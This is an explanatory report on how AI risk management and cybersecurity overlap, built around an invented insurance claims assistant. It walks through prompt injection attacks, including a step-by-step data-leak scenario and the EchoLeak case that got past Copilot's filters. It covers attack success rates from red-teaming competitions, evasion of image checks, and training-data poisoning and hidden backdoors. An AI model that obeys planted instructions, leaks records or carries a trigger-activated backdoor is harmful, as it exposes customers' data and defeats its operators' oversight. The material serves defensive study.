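# AI risk management and cybersecurity: attacks on AI systems, shared work and divided responsibility

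## What AI risk management and cybersecurity each cover

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems and the information in them against theft, tampering and disruption. AI risk management is the work of finding and reducing harm, intended or not, from an organisation's use of artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations that use AI usually give the two jobs to different people. The security team, usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects systems and data against attackers. The AI team, whatever its department is called, builds, configures, evaluates or governs the AI systems. The two jobs overlap when an outsider attacks or manipulates an AI system, because the organisation then has both a security incident and a misbehaving AI system.

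An AI system consists of a model and the software, data, prompts and tools through which an organisation uses it. The model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Prompts are written instructions sent to the model with each request. Tools are other programs the model can run, such as a database search.

The following invented example recurs throughout. An insurer runs a claims assistant built on a supplier's language model. A customer emails to ask what has happened to a claim for a burst pipe. The insurer's software passes the email to the model, together with the insurer's standing instructions. The model outputs a request for the customer's record, and the software fetches it. The model then drafts a reply, which the software sends. In routine cases no employee reads the reply first. The supplier is the developer because it trained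 the model, and the insurer is the deployer because it put the model to use. The assistant counts as an agent because it can take actions, such as looking up records and sending email, as well as produce text.

### What cybersecurity protects

Security specialists describe what they protect in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information, so one policyholder cannot read another's medical report. Integrity means that information and programs stay correct and complete, and nobody changes them without authority. A criminal who swaps the bank account number on an approved claim violates integrity, even if no confidential information leaks. Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them. An insurer whose claims system goes down the morning after a storm has lost availability, even if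 its records are safe.

All of these can fail without an attacker. A clerk can post a file to the wrong address, and a power cut can stop a data centre. Security teams plan for such accidents too, but attackers shape the work more than accidents do, because attackers look for weak spots and try again when an attempt fails.

Much of the guidance on both AI risk management and cybersecurity comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF; NIST, 2024) sorts cybersecurity work into six functions: Govern (set strategy, policy and roles), Identify (know the assets, suppliers and risks), Protect (put safeguards in place), Detect (find and analyse possible attacks), Respond (act on an incident) and Recover (restore what the incident damaged). Organisations can adopt the CSF voluntarily,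 though some governments require it. It lists outcomes to aim for and leaves the method to each organisation.

### What AI risk management adds

The counterpart for AI is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It has four functions: Govern (set policy and responsibilities across the organisation), Map (work out what a system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (test for those risks and track them) and Manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). The framework is also voluntary, and NIST is revising it, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

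NIST defines risk in the AI RMF as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. This definition does not require an attacker. The harm may also affect people outside the organisation, whole communities or the environment, whereas a security programme starts from the organisation's own systems and data.

The claims assistant could do a good deal of harm without any intruder. It might tell a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it does not, and the customer might then pay a builder. It might advise someone standing in a wet kitchen to photograph the fuse box, at the risk of an electric shock. It might recommend refusing claims from one district more often than similar claims from elsewhere, because the model learned from the insurer's past decisions, which had the same bias. In each case the records stay secret, unaltered and available, and a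 conventional security audit could find nothing wrong. NIST treats security as only one of several qualities that a trustworthy AI system needs, and lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable ones.

Privacy had much the same relationship with cybersecurity before AI risk did. NIST's CSF describes privacy and cybersecurity as independent disciplines whose objectives overlap in places. A stolen database can lead to identity theft, which concerns both. But a company can also embarrass people or discriminate against them through ordinary, authorised processing of their data, without any breach.

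Not every organisation has separate teams for AI risk management and cybersecurity. NIST observes that some organisations manage all their risks through a single enterprise-wide programme, while others manage them separately so that each gets enough attention. In a small firm, one person may have to cover the duties of both teams.

### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

Recent US government documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), federal departments and agencies must write SI in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier publications stay unchanged.

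In the technology industry, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the human, but the official meaning is far wider. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers everything that US law already classed as AI, namely any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. A program that sorts insurance claims by urgency therefore counts as SI, so the name doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

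NIST has followed the order. On 20 October 2026 it changed the name of a set of security controls it is developing for AI systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It did not alter documents it had already issued, and the AI RMF keeps its title. Elsewhere usage is mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is outside the executive branch, uses the older term in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Wiley's lawyers see a practical risk if federal wording diverges from industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. The order also starts work on a new legal definition, so the scope of the term could change. This report uses "AI" except in titles.

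### Three groups of risk

Two questions are enough to classify most cases: whether an AI system's behaviour caused or transmitted the harm, and whether there was a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If only the first is true, the case is an AI risk. If only the second is true, it is a security risk, and if both are true, it is a matter for both teams.

| Group | What happens at the insurer | Why it belongs there |
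|---|---|---|
| AI risk only | The assistant recommends refusing claims from one district more often than similar claims elsewhere. | The model learned the slant from old decisions. Nobody broke in and no record leaked. |
| Security only | A thief takes an adjuster's laptop with customer files on it. | The files are exposed, but no AI system played a part. |
| Security only | A criminal guesses a password and changes the account number on a payment. | The payment record has lost its integrity through an ordinary break-in. |
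| Both | A stranger plants an instruction in an email, and the assistant replies with another customer's records. | Confidentiality is gone, and the assistant's own behaviour was the way out. |
| Both | A fraudster slips false cases into the data from which a model learns, and the model later waves that person's claims through. | Someone tampered with data, and the damage appears as bad judgement by the model. |
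| Both | The assistant confuses two customers with the same name and sends one the other's file. | There is no attacker, but a stranger now has a confidential record. |

The planted instruction is prompt injection, and the false training cases are poisoning. The mix-up over names has no technical label and is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. An AI team may log it as one more error to correct, although the insurer may have to treat it as a data breach.

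Cases can also move from one group to another. If the stolen laptop holds a working login to the page where staff edit the assistant's standing instructions, the theft becomes an AI matter too, because the thief can change how the assistant behaves towards every customer.

Much of the overlap is familiar. NIST's AI RMF lists risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system and its data, and to the security of the underlying hardware and software, among those that AI shares with other software. The planted instruction is less familiar, because the attacker needs no password and installs no program. The attacker sends an ordinary text email through the channel that the insurer opened for customers.

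### The same symptom from an attack or a malfunction

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant has sent her another person's medical report. The insurer cannot tell the cause from the complaint alone. A stranger may have planted an instruction, or somebody may have stolen a staff password and used the assistant to fetch the report. The lookup tool may have searched by surname and returned the wrong file. The supplier may have updated the model, and the new version may mix up people in long email threads. Or an employee may have reworded the standing instructions without testing them.

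The security team would check its logs first. In most of these scenarios, it would find that the assistant's own account opened a record it had permission to open, and that a message left through the approved mail server. These events would not set off an alarm because they broke no rule. Only the stolen password is likely to leave a trace the team routinely looks for, such as a login from an unusual place.

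The AI team can run the same email through the assistant again, vary the wording, and compare the results with those from last week's version of the model. But it sees wrong answers all the time, so it may not find one more suspicious. It seldom knows whether the same sender wrote to other insurers that week, or whether an authorized person was using the staff account behind a request. GAO also points out that generative AI, which produces text or images, can give different outputs for identical inputs. If the leak does not happen again when the team reruns the email, the insurer has ruled out neither an attack nor a malfunction.

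Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, reach a similar view in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft that applies the CSF to AI. They write that the behaviour and weaknesses of AI systems are harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and harder to verify and diagnose when they appear. Investigators may need new expertise, tools and methods to diagnose attacks that work through a model's input, they add, and should know which version of a dataset a model was trained on, when it was trained and with what settings. Few security teams keep such records. The draft relies on expert judgement, drawn from workshops and a review of the literature, and does not measure how often teams get a diagnosis wrong. Still, it seems unlikely that either team could work through the causes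 listed above using only its own evidence.

An apparent accident can also be an attack. Bias is the standard example of harm without an attacker, but someone who can corrupt training data can introduce it on purpose. An assistant may be slow because an attacker is flooding it with requests, or because many customers are using it after a storm. The cause affects what the insurer should expect next. A faulty lookup will keep failing in the same way until someone repairs it, whereas an attacker who finds one email blocked can write a different one.

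### Attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI

The phrase "AI attack" covers two very different things. One is an attack on an AI system, which may require only a paragraph of typed English. The other is an attack that uses AI as a tool, which can target any computer.

GAO gives two examples from 2026 of attackers using AI, both from industry reporting. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to the password). The attacker reportedly got into several of the devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. In June, investigators described a laboratory in which AI agents collected attack techniques from published security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported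 which versions escaped detection. Neither operation required the victims to use AI. Stronger passwords and a second login step, both ordinary work for a security team, would have narrowed the gaps exploited in February.

Megas and colleagues make the same distinction in their draft and add one category. They use "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Thwart" for withstanding attacks that use AI, and "Defend" for using AI in an organisation's own cyber defence. This report is about the first, protecting AI systems from attack.

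Attacks carried out with AI matter here only where they change the danger to an AI system, which they do in at least one way. Megas and colleagues single out the speed and scale of such attacks and the ease of launching them. An attacker who wants a record from the claims assistant has to find a wording that works. A person typing by hand might try twenty in an evening, while a program that writes and varies emails could try thousands. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 would probably block all twenty of the typist's attempts but would probably let some of the program's through.

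AI tools for defence are also part of the subject, because they are AI systems themselves. Suppose the insurer's security team buys an assistant that reads suspicious emails and sorts them by urgency. Because it processes text written by attackers, an instruction planted in one email could make it mark the rest as harmless.

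## How outsiders manipulate a running AI system through its inputs

An outsider can often misuse an AI system without breaking into it, as with the instruction planted in an email to the claims assistant. The attacker changes only the input the system receives and leaves the model and its training data unaltered.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and of defences against them. NIST publishes a classification of these attacks, partly because machine-learning researchers and security specialists have tended to use different words for the same things. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), is a public draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It continues the AI 100-2 series under a new number, SP 2400-102. Like the 2025 edition, it sorts attacks by the stage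 of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain each of these in the earlier edition, which has the same title.

During training, an attacker may be able to poison the data the model learns from. Once the model is running, an outsider usually has to manipulate it through its inputs.

Attackers' goals largely match the three properties that security specialists protect. An attacker may want to disrupt a system (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract information from it (confidentiality). NIST classifies the last goal as a privacy compromise, which includes extracting secrets about the model itself. With generative AI, an attacker may also aim for misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on harmful requests.

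An attacker's capabilities are what they can access, such as training data, the model's code or the inputs to a running system. Often an attacker has only query access, which lets them send inputs and see the outputs, as every customer of the insurer can.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Even an outsider can have white-box knowledge of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Testers also assume white-box knowledge to find out how a system holds up in the worst case.

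Applied to the insurer, the scheme gives results like these:

| What the attacker does | Stage | What the attacker controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retouches a photograph so that a fraud check passes it | Deployment | The photograph | Integrity |
| Plants an instruction in an email and receives another customer's record | Deployment | The email | Privacy |
| Plants an instruction that sends the assistant into endless lookups | Deployment | The email | Availability |
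| Talks the assistant into writing a scam letter | Deployment | The attacker's own messages | Misuse |
| Slips false cases into the data from which a model learns | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity |

One technique can serve several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identifier (NISTAML.015) each time. An incident record therefore needs to include both the technique and the harm. Their classification leaves out ordinary attacks on the computers that run an AI system, such as the theft of a laptop, and faults that occur without an attacker, such as a mix-up between two customers with the same name.

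The 2025 edition had only a short section on agents. NIST (2026) announced the new draft as focused on attacks on agents and the measures against them, and the draft has a separate index of those attacks. The change of emphasis makes sense because an agent may act on a successful attack, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices. If a model only produces text, a successful attack yields bad text, which a person may still notice before anything happens.

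### Evasion

Evasion, the oldest type of attack on running models, means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers described ways to evade the linear models in spam filters in 2004. About ten years later, researchers found the same weakness in image-recognition models.

Suppose the insurer uses a second model to sort photographs of damage into "genuine" and "suspicious". The attacker's problem is to find a change *d* such that

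*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

Here *x* is the original photograph, stored as a list of pixel brightness values, *f* is the model, and *f*(*x*) is the model's output for that photograph. The change *d* lists one small adjustment per pixel, and the bars around *d* denote its size. Researchers may measure size as the largest adjustment to any pixel, the number of pixels adjusted, or the overall distance between the original and altered photographs. The bound *e* is the largest size allowed, and researchers usually set it so low that a person would not notice the difference. If the model has only two possible outputs, any change of output gives the fraudster what he wants. If it has many, the attacker may require a particular wrong output *t*, so that *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*.

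Changes too small to see can alter a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the photograph if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size is 0.01. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 1, so a photograph that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the model no longer flags it. Modern models are far more complicated, but tiny adjustments can add up in them in much the same way.

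A white-box attacker can calculate the best direction in which to change each pixel. A black-box attacker can submit slightly different versions of an input and see how the system classifies each one. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, calculate the changes using that model, and try the altered input on the real system. This often succeeds because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar weaknesses.

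The change can also be physical. Researchers have printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else.

Fraudsters have used cruder disguises. Several US states used a service called ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues write that in the second half of 2020 the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

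A wig changes an image more than any sensible value of *e* would allow. The formula describes the attacks researchers have studied most, but real attackers seem to use simpler methods. In another case described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 as evasion attempts, which used cropping, masking and blurring. Since they looked only at uncertain cases, the count excludes any attempts that the detector confidently passed. Still, an insurer that tested its photo check only against invisible pixel changes would probably be testing for the wrong kind of attack.

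### Prompt injection

If a photo check can give only two answers, an attacker can at most change one to the other. A language model can produce any text, including a request to run a tool, so prompt injection can make the system perform a different task.

The weakness comes from how the software and the model work together. The insurer's software joins each email to the standing instructions, splits the combined text into tokens (words or parts of words), and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the output is complete. Every earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. If the model's output triggers a record lookup, the software adds the record to the same sequence.

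The software puts special markers around the standing instructions, and developers train models to give priority to the text between them. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input, and training only makes the model more likely to treat that input as information rather than instructions. A sentence in a customer's email can therefore still act as an instruction.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST describes this kind of manipulation as a new form of an old security problem, which arises whenever a system fails to separate its own trusted instructions from data supplied by outsiders. For example, visitors to some websites could type database commands into a box meant for their name, and the database would run them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's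 text to the database separately, so that the text is never run as a command. Current language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the text into it. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the system processes for someone else. For example, an honest customer might forward a plumber's invoice that contains a planted instruction, which the customer may not be able to see because it can be white text on a white background. An email from the attacker to the claims assistant is less clear-cut because it is both a request and a piece of content. It counts as indirect here because the assistant handles the email on the insurer's behalf.

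Someone who attacks a chatbot directly can normally reach only what the chatbot makes available to them, but an indirect attack uses the access of whoever the system is working for. That may be an employee with years of confidential correspondence.

### Private data, outsiders' content and a way out

How much damage a planted instruction can do depends mostly on what data the model can read and what actions it can take. If a first version of the claims assistant sees only the incoming email and drafts a reply for an employee to check, a stranger could make the draft rude or wrong but couldn't steal anything. If the insurer then connects the assistant to customer records, private data can end up in a draft, though an employee who is paying attention will catch it before the reply is sent. Once the assistant also sends replies without review, the stranger can receive the data.

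Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send information out. The claims assistant has all three by design, because it could hardly answer questions about claims without them.

An attack on it would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker emails the address that the insurer publishes for customers. The message looks like a question about a claim, and part of it is worded as an instruction to look up another person.
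2. The software joins the email to the standing instructions and passes both to the model.
3. The model outputs a request for the other person's record. In many attempts it will not, and the attack ends here.
4. The software checks whether the assistant may open that record. It may, because it has to serve every customer.
5. The record joins the sequence, and the model drafts a reply that contains details from it.
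6. The software sends the reply to the attacker. No employee has seen it.

At step 4, the software checked whether the assistant was entitled to open the information, and the assistant passed. The insurer also needed it to check whether the person who had written in was entitled to see that information.

Willison's combination explains how data gets out, but an attacker can do harm without stealing anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user reads the summary and misses the deadline. No information has left the mailbox, so a security team watching for leaks would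 not notice the attack.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 security researchers published an attack of this kind, which they called EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and documents. EchoLeak is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack in which the attacker controlled a single email to an employee and a server to collect the results. The attack required no login, and researchers call it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

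Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, the software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. The search could return the attacker's email along with the employee's confidential documents. The model would then receive an outsider's text and private data in one sequence.

Willison explains that attacks of this kind usually get the data out through a link. The planted text causes the model to include a link in its answer with private data in the address. When someone clicks the link, the attacker's server records the full address, including the data. EchoLeak used an image instead, which required no click because the program that displays the answer loads images automatically.

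Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter to remove suspicious links, but Reddy and Gujral show that the attack got past both, one after the other.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw could leak anything in Copilot's context, the material the software had gathered for the model. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

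The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* carried Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached sensitive data. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know. Customers would have had little evidence to check for themselves, since the attack consisted of Copilot retrieving documents it had permission to retrieve.

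Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, but Willison called it an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products.

### How often attacks succeed

EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in one product, but not how often a planted instruction works. To measure that, testers run many attacks and calculate the attack success rate, the share in which the system does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on who designed the attacks.

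CAISI demonstrated this in tests published in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank). In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task, but the data it must process contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

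The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with attackers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by suiting the tasks it was built on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

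The model was the same throughout, so the 11% mainly measured how well it resisted attacks that were already public. Any low score on a fixed list of attacks is open to the same doubt, because real attackers can write new ones.

More recent results come from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't hint at it.

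Participants in the competition made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgement, and they submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts. If only submitted attempts were counted, the overall success rate would be about 13%, roughly four times as high.

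Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would rarely know. That seems fair for a single attempt. But 0.5% should not be read as a ceiling on what a patient attacker can achieve, and the competition did not allow attacks that develop over several exchanges.

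The ranking of models also warrants some caution. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people accounted for many of the successes. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. Several of the paper's co-authors work for companies whose models were tested, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Attacks that worked against more resistant models often worked against less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare. An insurer that picks a less resistant model may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against a more resistant one.

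### One try and many

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same attack can fail at nine o'clock and work at five past. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the competition, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

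Actual success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. CAISI repeated five of its harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80%, when the formula predicts almost 100%. This is probably because the average covers very different tasks. If the attack eventually succeeds on four tasks but never on the fifth, the average stops at 80% however long the attacker persists.

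Averages can also mislead about severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. File theft rarely succeeded, but a single success would be disastrous. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could enable many further attacks.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. They come from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, and VentureBeat summarised them after the card appeared in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least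 one success would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. A single success rate for Opus 4.6 is therefore incomplete without the setting it refers to.

An attacker who can see the replies may also learn from each failure how to word the next attempt better, which the formula does not account for. CAISI's 25 tries repeated the same attack, whereas the competitors could revise theirs after every response.

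Later models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. On tests of coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 did better than one earlier Anthropic model but worse than another. Anthropic released its successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Published rates go out of date quickly, so an insurer may be relying on figures for a model its supplier has already replaced.

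Other developers now also use outside testers to check for prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, lists Gray Swan's prompt injection tests and a public bug bounty among its third-party evaluations.

These percentages do not measure the risk to the claims assistant. An attacker would know less than the competitors did, because the insurer does not publish the assistant's standing instructions or the names of its tools. But the attacker could write to it every day for a year and read every reply. The insurer would learn more by having testers repeatedly try new attacks on its own assistant, and by counting leaked medical reports separately from rude answers.

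## Attacks on training data, model files and model secrets

Even if the insurer screened every incoming email perfectly, its assistant could still be compromised. An attacker can poison the data a model learns from or looks up, tamper with the files and programs an organisation downloads to run the model, or try to obtain the model's secrets. Some of these attacks happen months before the insurer switches the assistant on.

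### Where an attacker can poison data

A language model learns in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Some systems, such as Copilot, also look up documents for the model while it is running.

To poison pre-training data, an attacker has to publish text where the developer's collection programs will find it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used for pre-training.

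Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less. If the insurer fine-tunes a fraud model on past claims, everyone who files a claim supplies training data. A fraud ring could file small, plausible claims through one repair firm for two years, and the model would learn to treat the firm's invoices as safe.

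Poisoning a document that an AI assistant looks up leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the assistant consults a list of approved repair firms on a shared drive, and someone with editing rights adds a fake firm. The assistant may recommend that firm from the next question onwards, and stops once an employee corrects the list. If the planted text is an instruction rather than false information, the attack is indirect prompt injection. The security team can get the drive's edit history to see who made the change. The AI team can check its logs, if it keeps them, to see which documents went into each answer.

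Poisoned training data is much harder to trace. Training blends the effects of all the examples into the model's parameters, and no log links an answer to a particular training document.

### Backdoors and the 250-document study

A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, such as a phrase, a name or a mark in the corner of a photograph. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the backdoor. The insurer's photo check could assess damage correctly for a year and still pass any picture with a certain sticker on the wall.

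Earlier research on pre-training usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

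The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this fairly harmless behavior partly because they could measure it directly on a newly pre-trained model. They measured it by perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

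For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which here would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, but producing 155,000 without anyone noticing them would be a considerable operation.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poison.

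The results are less alarming than the figure of 250 documents makes them sound. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also argues, apparently correctly, that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any particular document into the training data rather than the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But a developer can no longer assume that a bigger dataset will dilute the poison until it has no effect.

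### Why screening items one by one can fail

Dilution can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the lists it produced, none of which contained any German, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German.

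The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Extra training time does not explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Even training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

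Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so training can link German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the German then does not appear in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for number lists. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the hidden behaviour that the copy picks up is

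*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 76%. The formula does not explain everything, because another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

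This makes the attack hard to catch by screening data. Suppose the insurer buys 5,000 fine-tuning examples from a contractor. A reviewer reads every example and finds nothing wrong, then fine-tunes a trial model on the batch alone and again finds nothing. The backdoor appears only after the insurer fine-tunes a model on the batch together with its own clean examples, and only in tests that include a trigger the reviewer doesn't know.

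Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings the researchers tried. They therefore suggest removing or standardising features that identify an example's source before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this as a defence. Their language experiments used only two small models and poisoned data they built themselves, and they did not test pre-training. The number lists also require the poisoned data to come from the same base model as the one being trained. Not every version of the effect has this requirement. In a small image classifier, mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner made the network misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds, and 60.5% once the researchers added clean digits.

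If the insurer suspects that its own fine-tuned model was poisoned, the AI team has the datasets, earlier versions and test results, and the security team can find out who had write access to the storage that held the training examples. If the suspicion concerns pre-training data, the supplier holds nearly all the evidence, and the insurer sees only how the model behaves.

### Model files that run programs

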